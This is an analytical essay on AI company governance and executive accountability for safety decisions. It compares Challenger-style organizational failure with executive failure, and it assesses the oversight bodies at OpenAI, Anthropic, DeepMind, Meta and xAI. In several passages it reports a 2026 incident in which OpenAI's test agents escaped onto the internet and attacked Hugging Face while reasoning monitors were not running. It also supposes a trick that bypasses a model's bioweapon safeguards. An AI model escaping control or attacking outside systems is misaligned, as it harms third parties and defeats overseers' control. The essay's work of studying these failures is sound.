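There is partial evidence for the first condition, a warning. The emails are documentary evidence and reached top executives, but it isn't known whether the employees warned of serious harm or only of poor practice. There is also partial evidence of a competing interest, because the executives reportedly gave the release schedule as their reason, although the main model in the attack was not for sale. This is more direct evidence that a deadline influenced a safety decision than there was for any of the earlier OpenAI releases.

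The executives apparently knew that some employees considered the monitoring inadequate, and they went ahead. Public evidence does not yet establish that they understood what could follow, so it does not show that they made a knowing choice. At Millstone, by contrast, the regulator had told the trustees about the problems in person.

There appears to be no public account of executives at Anthropic, Google or Meta dismissing a warning before their companies' incidents. Coxon's account of his months at Anthropic also favours the company. On present evidence, these incidents look like ordinary organizational failures, but outsiders know much less about the three companies' internal discussions than about OpenAI's.

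In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 after its researchers raised concerns. Months earlier, however, executives had reportedly told worried employees that the tests must go faster. The July attack may have taught the executives about a danger they had not understood, which would be evidence that they had not knowingly accepted it. Or they may have understood the danger well enough before the attack, and started to act on it only when ignoring it began to harm the company.

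## Other explanations of the same evidence

OpenAI's executives may have known what they were risking before July 2026, but other explanations fit much of the same record. They may have honestly misjudged the danger, or the attack on Hugging Face may have been a normal accident. The company's standards may have slipped so gradually that nobody noticed. Executives may sincerely believe that the world is safer if their company builds powerful AI first, or they may want to slow down but feel unable to unless their rivals do too. To choose among these explanations, we need evidence that we would expect to find if one were true but not if the others were.

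The sociologist Diane Vaughan faced a similar choice when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She first suspected something close to executive failure but settled on a different explanation.

### Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch

Rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets on the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission found that O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights for years and that NASA had kept flying.

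Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and her theory at the time was that competition and scarce resources push organizations to break rules. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she compared the three most controversial rule violations alleged in the commission's report with NASA's own documents. Thirteen months into the project, she discovered that NASA had followed the rules in all three cases.

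In 1985, NASA managers put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, then waived it before each later flight that year. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review. A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had finished that review, but the commissioners thought "waive" meant "ignore".

Other words that sound damning meant something different inside the agency. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the engineers' charts for the boosters. Vaughan found that the same phrase appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required its engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, but "catastrophe" was an official category that covered more than 700 parts, so his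 readers did not take it as a special alarm.

Vaughan found that managers and engineers repeatedly noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, their decision became a precedent for accepting a little more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Even the engineers who opposed the final launch had written the analyses that justified earlier launches.

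Production pressure still mattered in Vaughan's account, because it influenced what everybody considered normal. One manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea, whereas damaged O-rings had no serious economic consequences. Higher levels of review also received less information. Engineers argued about risks for a whole day at the lowest level, but the top level got two pages and ten minutes.

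The commission missed much of this partly because it had only three months. Also, of the 15 working engineers who discussed the launch the night before, it called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed it.

The public record on OpenAI may have a similar bias, because employees who objected to a decision have more reason to talk to reporters than those who agreed with it. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring may have used words that sound more or less alarming in a newspaper than they did inside the company. Vaughan could check this at NASA because she had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, but nobody outside OpenAI has anything comparable.

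### Who decided what was normal?

Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's explanation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected more strongly, using evidence from Vaughan's own book. Vaughan had written that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". They had also cut testing and safety staff and ignored a 1984 warning from the agency's own safety panel that the shuttle was not ready for routine operation. Allinson added that NASA had chosen Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four for engineering. He thought such decisions could not be called routine.

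Vaughan and Allinson partly describe different people. Senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had heard about the engineers' objections. They had an obvious reason to say so, but if their testimony is true, the warning never reached the top and the launch decision does not meet the first condition for executive failure. The cuts to safety work are a better candidate for executive failure, because top officials made them and disregarded a formal warning. The staff may have followed the rules while their leaders knowingly took risks with the budget and schedule that everyone else came to accept.

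Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, argue that safety research has paid too little attention to power, including the power to say what caused an accident. After two Boeing 737 crashes, the company's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder control units turned out to need a very expensive repair, and crashes of this kind stopped after Boeing made the repair.

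OpenAI wrote the main account of what its staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to check the account but doesn't make it false. Dekker and Nyce point out that investigators often blame the people closest to an accident even when no one is trying to protect the bosses, because those people's part in it is easiest to prove.

Perrow's account of the 2008 crisis raises a sharper objection. He wrote that elites had crafted the beliefs that others blamed for the crisis. If he was right, an executive can't excuse himself by showing that everyone in his company believed the same thing, because he may have encouraged the belief. But an accuser would have to show that the executive knew better. David Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" when he left OpenAI, and no public evidence shows that its leaders encouraged the optimism without sharing it.

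### Gradual drift

Safety can also decline through many small decisions that each seem sensible. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this drift into failure. His example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a nut in the tail wore out and the pilots could no longer control the plane.

The manufacturer introduced the design in the 1960s and recommended greasing this mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had reached 700 hours by 1985, then rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. No single step after 1985 lengthened it by more than 60 percent, but the final interval was at least seven times the original. Committees that included regulators developed the maintenance standards, and Dekker thinks each decision made sense to the people who made it. The part recovered from the sea showed no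 sign of adequate greasing even at the last scheduled time, so the schedule was not the only problem.

An airline that cuts maintenance knows immediately how much money it saves, but can't easily measure how much safety it loses. Each safe landing makes the last change seem harmless. Dekker quotes the safety researchers Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, who wrote that organizations migrate towards accidents under pressure to save money "in an aggressive, competitive environment". Drift and executive failure therefore both predict commercial pressure, so finding it at an AI company does not help us choose between them.

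If drift is the explanation, we would expect a series of small relaxations, each based on the apparent success of the one before, without anybody ever deciding to accept a serious danger. We would also expect new managers to repeat the pattern if nothing else changes. NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing. According to *System Effects*, anomalies on shuttle flights were so normal that neither the falling foam nor the eroding O-rings had stood out as a signal.

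OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits this pattern well. Its staff treated the early signs of trouble as problems to fix and then resumed the hacking tests, much as NASA repaired its boosters and flew again. The reduction in testing time in 2024 and 2025 may also be drift, if the reported figures are comparable.

The executives' reported reply to the two worried employees, which cited the release schedule, is harder to explain as drift. But managers and engineers at NASA also routinely traded safety against cost and schedule, and regarded this as part of the job. The full emails might settle the question, since drift would be a plausible excuse if the employees asked for better monitoring in general terms, but a poor one if they described how agents could escape and attack someone.

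### Honest mistakes and normal accidents

An executive who honestly misjudges a danger should say the same things in private as in public, and should change course when shown better evidence. His mistakes should also sometimes make the company too careful. OpenAI made such a mistake in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse, then reported no strong evidence of any. But it had no large business to protect then. If its mistakes since ChatGPT all turned out to favour earlier releases, honest misjudgement would be a less convincing explanation. Outsiders can't count the overcautious mistakes, because they can't test a model that a company has held back.

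Managers can sincerely believe a careless estimate of risk. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while Feynman used data from past flights and got about 1 in 100. *Challenger*'s last flight was the program's 25th. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 launches was about 22 percent by Feynman's estimate and 0.025 percent by management's. Allinson describes the official figure as little more than guesswork. Managers who believed it had not knowingly accepted the risk Feynman calculated, but they had not tried very hard to find out what the risk was.

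Unlike the executive-failure explanation, normal accident theory predicts that careful companies will have accidents too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents during tests in 2026, as one would expect if either the technology itself were hard to contain or all four companies were hurrying.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow for treating complexity and tight coupling as fixed features of an industry, when engineers can often choose how much of each to build in. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

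OpenAI also had choices about its design. It could cut off its most capable models' internet access during an 11-day pause, so the accident probably wasn't inevitable. But OpenAI may not have understood before July how badly it needed to do this, in which case the accident came more from misjudgement than from complexity.

### The belief that building first is safer

Anthropic's leaders say that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. An executive who believes this may go ahead with a release he knows is dangerous because he thinks waiting would be more dangerous. He would meet the second condition for executive failure, a knowing choice, but not the third, because he put safety, as he understood it, first.

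The belief is very convenient for a company with a product to sell, but the founders of these companies didn't invent it to protect their sales. OpenAI's founders were writing about safety in 2015, long before they had a product. Anthropic, however, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, after a year in which its revenue grew roughly twelvefold. The timing fits Perrow's suspicion that elites adjust their beliefs to suit their interests, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation that its rivals were not going to stop.

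A company that sincerely believes it must stay ahead so that a careful developer sets the standard should be willing to slow down once it has a comfortable lead. An executive who mainly wants money would probably find another reason to continue. Anthropic's policy refers to a "significant lead" over competitors, so outsiders could test the company's sincerity if it ever had one. The lead changes hands about every seven weeks, so it may be a long time before they can.

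### A race that no company can leave alone

Even executives who dislike the race may feel unable to leave it. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to wait for more safety work or rush out a model. Higher numbers below mean better results for the companies.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 for each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| Company rushes | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

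If the rival waits, the company gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If the rival rushes, it gets 1 by rushing and 0 by waiting. The rival is in the same position, so each does better by rushing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

A promise to wait doesn't solve the problem, because each company would do better by breaking it, but a legal penalty can. If a law takes 2 points from any company that rushes, a company gets 2 by rushing while its rival waits and minus 1 if both rush. Waiting is then better in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 1 point.

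An executive trapped by competition can still commit executive failure. One who knows that a release could seriously hurt people, and goes ahead to keep up with a competitor, still meets the conditions of warning, knowing choice and competing interest. Northeast Utilities' executives were also preparing for competition. The trap matters more for the remedy, because a replacement would face the same incentives.

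Companies also have more room to delay than the model's numbers suggest. The model predicts that no company will wait alone, but OpenAI paused twice and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed Muse. A short delay may do a company little harm, and a serious accident may hurt it more than falling behind would.

An executive in this trap should welcome a rule that makes every company wait, since it would raise his result from 1, when both companies rush, to 3, when both wait. But an executive who benefits from the race should resist the rule, perhaps because he expects to win or expects the public to bear most of the losses from an accident. If his result is 3 when both rush and 2 when both wait, the rule would make him worse off.

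### Do the companies want a common rule?

Several of them say publicly that they do. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

Three days later, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

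These statements are consistent with executives being trapped, but they are weak evidence of it because executives give up so little by making them. Evaluators may catch dangerous practices, but their presence does not oblige a company to slow down. An executive who thinks Congress will do nothing can safely ask it to act. Large companies may also like rules that burden smaller competitors. If complying with a law cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in less than half a day at its third-quarter rate, while a small start-up might have to close. Musk's company would benefit if the leading developers slowed down while it caught up.

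Companies' actions on particular bills are better evidence, because a bill might pass and cost them money. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) explains that Perrow thought powerful industries "captured" the agencies meant to oversee them, partly by lobbying legislators. A company could therefore support regulation in principle while weakening the details of particular bills.

In June 2023, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The company had argued that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk.

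The companies disagreed over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the bill's sponsor, arguing that the federal government should regulate the risks of these models. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken parts of the bill, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill.

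The trap does not easily explain OpenAI's opposition, because the bill would have bound its main American competitors too. OpenAI could reply that one state's law can't restrain developers abroad, and that its 2026 call for national rules is consistent with what it said in 2024. Opposing one bill also doesn't prove that a company opposes all regulation, since the bill may be badly written.

Political spending since then shows a similar split. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that a new political group, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The group says it wants a national framework instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state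 AI safety bill. Meta set up its own groups to oppose state AI rules. Anthropic endorsed a later California safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards.

The evidence of being trapped or sincere is strongest for Anthropic, which has supported particular bills and paid to promote regulation. A reputation for safety may also help it sell to cautious businesses, so its motives could still be partly commercial. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it asks for national rules while its president funds a campaign against state rules. Meta comes closest to the test's prediction for a company that benefits from the race, though Zuckerberg may sincerely think the danger is small.

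In the table below, a plus sign means we would expect the finding if the explanation were true, a minus sign means the finding would surprise us, and a zero means the explanation makes little difference to whether we would expect it. Where several explanations have a plus in the same row, we can't use that finding to choose between them.

| Finding | Executive failure | Honest misjudgement | Normal accident | Drift | Sincere belief | Competitive trap |
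|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spent less time on testing in 2024 and 2025 | + | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| Safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards if rivals have them | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Altman's account of legal advice differed from the lawyer's, according to Murati | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's staff missed the importance of early signs before the July attack | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
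| Executives reportedly answered a warning by citing the release schedule | + | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Four developers had similar incidents | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| OpenAI paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
| Anthropic and OpenAI called for common rules | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |

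## Arrangements inside a company that could stop an executive

In the last chapter of *The Next Catastrophe* (p. 294), Perrow wrote that the remedy for executive failure is to replace the executive. He thought this was difficult because the board is supposed to replace the executive, and corporate executives in effect choose their own boards. Shareholders formally elect the directors, but in most large companies they vote on a list with one candidate for each seat, and the chief executive often influences who is on the list. Directors also learn about the company mainly from the people they are supposed to supervise.

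Any arrangement for stopping an executive has to overcome this difficulty. Four questions help to show whether it can:

1. Information: does it learn of warnings without relying on the executive to pass them on?
2. Power: can it stop a release?
3. Independence: can the executive remove its members, or starve it of money and staff?
4. Interest: does it gain if the release goes ahead?

One bad answer can make an arrangement useless even if the other answers are good. For example, a committee with the power to halt a launch has no reason to use it if nobody tells it about the danger. Even four good answers may not be enough, since OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 and still had to take him back.

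### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members OpenAI named at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Kolter was still the chair in September 2026.

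The committee has held its present position since October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, but they agreed not to object in return for a list of conditions that OpenAI accepted.

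Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Kolter can't be a director of the company, but he has "full observation rights" at its board meetings (Fortune, 2025). The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

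These are unusually strong powers for a board committee, and the committee has used them. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. He also said nobody had pushed back. Because he was under oath, this is good evidence that the committee can hold up a launch. But the public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee. And if OpenAI's executives accepted every delay, the committee has never had to stop an executive who was determined to go ahead.

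The committee's main weakness is its limited access to information. Kolter receives what the company regularly gives its own board, plus any other safety information that board receives from the company. If executives keep a warning from the company's board, the agreement doesn't require anyone to tell Kolter. He can ask questions, but he has to know what to ask about. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about agents escaping onto the internet before they attacked Hugging Face.

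The power to halt releases would not have prevented that attack, because it happened during a test and the main model involved was never meant for release. The committee also has a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That right might cover testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it.

The committee's independence from the company is also in doubt. Apart from Kolter, the nonprofit and the company had the same directors in September 2026, including Altman. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to reduce this overlap. Within a year, the nonprofit was to have at least one director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. With about a month left, OpenAI hadn't named one. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both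 boards, and both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But reading OpenAI's test results properly would be a lot of work for the committee's four part-time directors.

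The nonprofit also owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion. If a successful launch raised their value by one percent, the nonprofit would have about $2 billion more to give away. Giving money away is a better use of it than most, but the potential gain still gives the nonprofit's directors a reason to want the launch.

The 2025 conditions may not be permanent either, although neither side can end the agreement alone. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

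### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. As the company explained in 2023, the law allows the directors of such a corporation to consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic's founders thought this was not enough, so the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

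The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Under Anthropic's October prospectus, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it, and none of them has a financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust.

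Among the arrangements at leading developers, the Trust answers Perrow's objection most directly, because the executives don't choose the trustees, who choose most of the board. But the Trust has only indirect influence over releases. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss Dario Amodei. It would have to change the directors and hope that the new ones dismissed him or held the model back. There appears to be no public case of the Trust removing a director or of its appointees blocking a launch.

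The Trust gets advance notice of certain major board decisions, but releasing a model may not be one of them. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees might need help understanding a technical warning even if they received one.

People can also take away the Trust's power, but it is hard to establish who. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, citing a Harvard law paper that nevertheless preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. In October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the Trust's consent to convert its special shares. The writer concluded that any rule for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. After reading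 the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The accounts may differ because the share sale changed the rules.

If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei still couldn't do it alone. According to Financial Express, the founders hold their 50.1 percent of the general votes through a company in which each continuing founder has one vote. Amodei would have to persuade other founders and enough of the staff. But they own the most valuable stakes, so they would be judging a costly safety decision with a great deal of their own money involved.

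Ordinary investors have much less influence. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Such a supplier gains when Anthropic needs more computing, but business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

*Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its board's nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules exempt the company from having an independent nominating committee because the Trust controls the board. The Trust still elects its own directors, so Amodei's place on the committee probably matters most for the other seats, but it gives her the kind of influence Perrow complained about. The report also names two of the Trust's appointees, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell,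 as members of a new safety and risk committee.

The second appointment is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who became a trustee in January 2026. He stepped down within the year to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, the company announced. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee. But if trustees can expect well-paid jobs at the company, they can gain from its goodwill even though they own no shares.

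### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers rely on committees of their own managers. Google DeepMind has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and another executive, Helen King. The company also has an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder. Its February 2025 framework gives these councils, or a similar one at Google, the job of approving the company's plan when a model comes close to a dangerous capability.

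Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team decides on releases and can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Such managers are likely to hear about a problem early and understand it, which is an advantage over part-time directors, but they work for the executive they might have to stop. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace any directors who tried to overrule him. Meta's delay of Muse shows that its leaders can hold a model back when they want to, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forced them to.

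xAI has even less. It was a public benefit corporation until 2024, when it gave up that status, as CNBC reported the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. No committee is publicly known to have the power to stop him.

| Arrangement | Information | Power to stop a release | Can the executive remove or starve it? | Interest in the release |
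|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mostly from the company, though it can ask for more | Yes | Not alone, but the nonprofit's directors could | The nonprofit owns shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of certain board decisions | Only by changing the board | Not alone, but perhaps with other founders and the staff | Trustees own no shares |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Direct, because members are insiders | Yes, unless more senior executives overrule them | Yes | Members are employees |
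| Meta's leadership team | Direct, because members are insiders | Yes, unless Zuckerberg overrules it | Yes | Members are employees |
| xAI | No separate body publicly known | Musk decides | Not applicable | Musk is the largest owner |

### An objection two days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Tuesday its safety lead discovers a simple trick that gets past the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. She wants two weeks to fix it. The chief executive thinks she is exaggerating and wants to launch on time.

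At OpenAI, she would first go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are employees. It advises Altman or someone he appoints, who can accept or reject its advice. If that person rejects it, the Safety and Security Committee can still halt the launch. But the committee may have finished its review the week before, and it will learn of the new problem only if someone tells the company's board or a committee member.

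A lot depends on whether she calls Kolter. If she does, and the committee agrees with her, Altman can't launch without breaking the company's contract with the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors could try to reduce the committee's authority, but they would have to notify California's attorney general first, who would probably ask why they were rushing. The call is risky for her, though. Mikita Balesni says he took his concerns to a board member, and OpenAI later fired him, though the company gives a different reason.

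Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave launch decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, another founder. If that arrangement still holds and both men want to launch, anyone trying to stop them would need the board's support.

According to loops, Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026, one of them empty. The Trust had appointed three of the six sitting directors: Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the Trust's three appointees voted to delay a launch and the others voted for it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break the tie and the launch would go ahead, even though the Trust is supposed to control the board.

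The Trust had the right to fill the empty seat. If the trustees had filled it with someone who shared their appointees' view, the vote would have been four to three for a delay. They could still fill it on Wednesday, but they would have to hear about the problem, agree on a candidate and complete the paperwork within a day. The rule on ties may also have changed when Anthropic adopted new governance documents for its share sale.

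OpenAI's committee is better suited to an emergency because it can act on a single release. Anthropic's Trust can replace most of the directors, which is more useful when a board keeps ignoring warnings. Neither body can help much if the safety lead reports her concerns only to her boss.

### Internal auditors

Large companies in other industries often have staff whose job is to tell the board what managers don't. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* and *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI developers hire such staff too.

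In the system he describes, the people who create a risk are the first line of defence. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and product managers who train and release the models. The second line is made up of specialists, such as a safety team, who help them manage the risk and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing what they claim. The auditors work for the company, but they report directly to the board, and senior managers have no authority over them.

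An auditor can be useful without being better at AI research than the researchers. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the models it uses internally, but after the attack on Hugging Face it admitted that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor could have asked for a list of tests and a list of those being monitored, and compared the two. This would have taken some persistence but not much technical insight. The auditor could then have told the directors in June, and the executives would have struggled to call the problem a disgruntled employee's opinion.

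Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down and cost money, that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he expects, and that those benefits depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems. An auditor who checks only whether staff have followed the written procedure would have found nothing wrong with many of NASA's decisions about the O-rings. Auditors also have no power over releases, so they can help only if the directors who read their reports are prepared to act.

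### Risk officers, and the evidence from banks

A chief risk officer, a post common in banks, is more involved in daily decisions. The officer tracks dangers across the whole company and can object before a decision is made. But if the officer reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive can ignore the objection or dismiss the officer.

Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied this and pointed to a review by the accounting firm KPMG, which had rejected his allegations. The government had rescued the bank from near collapse in 2008. Whoever is right about the dismissal, a risk officer is safer if only the board can dismiss him, and the board is better informed if he can meet the directors without the chief executive.

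The best-known evidence on whether such officers help comes from Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at each of a set of large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks). The index took account of whether there was a chief risk officer, how active and experienced the board's risk committee was, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, which they used as a measure of the officer's influence.

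They then looked at the financial crisis. Companies with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and did better in the crisis years, both in their business and on the stock market. These companies also had less "tail risk", which the researchers measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

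Banks choose their own risk officers, which makes the officers' effect hard to isolate. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, and the officer then gets credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, so that banks that had always been cautious would not distort the result. But this method can't rule out that a board became more cautious in a particular year, and hired a strong officer and cut the bank's risks for that reason.

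Requiring a reckless AI developer to hire a risk officer would help if the officers themselves made the banks safer. But if cautious boards explain the result, the developer would hire someone weak and carry on as before. Bankers also have decades of data on bad loans, whereas a risk officer at an AI company would often have to argue about an accident that had never happened. The study gives reason to expect some benefit, especially if the officer has real standing in the company, but it can't show how much.

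### Ways for staff to report a danger

A protected reporting channel lets employees warn a director, an auditor or someone outside the company without going through their managers or giving their names. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned top executives in 2026 about poor monitoring could have used one to reach Kolter, who had the power to demand an answer.

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline in 2024, and Anthropic promised a way for staff to report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. But anonymity is hard to preserve in a specialized team. If five people ran a test and one of them complains about it, their boss knows the complaint probably came from one of the five. A company can also say it is punishing someone for sharing confidential information when it really objects to the complaint, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason is real, as they do with the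 three researchers OpenAI fired. Former staff may also have had money at stake, as they did under OpenAI's old exit agreements.

Who reads an employee's complaint also matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he got an official warning for sending the board his memo about security. A channel for complaints is much more useful if a director must record each one and reply to it, because an executive can't later claim that nobody told the board.

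### Pay that depends on what happens later

Deferred pay is meant to make an executive bear some of the losses that a risky decision causes years later. Suppose an executive earns a $10 million bonus, and the board pays half of it at once and holds the rest for three years. If it turns out that he ignored a safety warning, he loses the second half. The board can also make him return the first half, which is called a clawback.

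Boards have withheld or taken back executives' pay, although usually after a scandal. Wells Fargo's directors cancelled or recovered about $69 million of pay from the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Regulators had already fined the bank.

The sums would have to be far larger to matter to the founders of AI companies. Losing $5 million would affect an Anthropic founder about as much as a two-cent fall in the share price. Founders would notice only if they risked losing a large part of their shares or had to keep them for many years after a release. Since the founders hold most of the general votes, they would more or less have to impose such a rule on themselves.

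The rule could also backfire, because an executive who loses his bonus whenever there is an accident has a good reason to hide accidents. It would be better to punish him for ignoring a warning or concealing an incident, and to let him keep his bonus if he reports a problem promptly.

### Release rules that only the board can waive

A board could write down what a model must pass before release and forbid anyone else to make exceptions. An executive who wanted to launch early would then have to ask the directors for an exception and give his reasons. If the reasons were false, a document would prove that he gave them. If they were true and the directors agreed, the directors would share the responsibility. Either way, an accuser would have much better evidence of whether he had been warned and chose knowingly than exists for any release so far.

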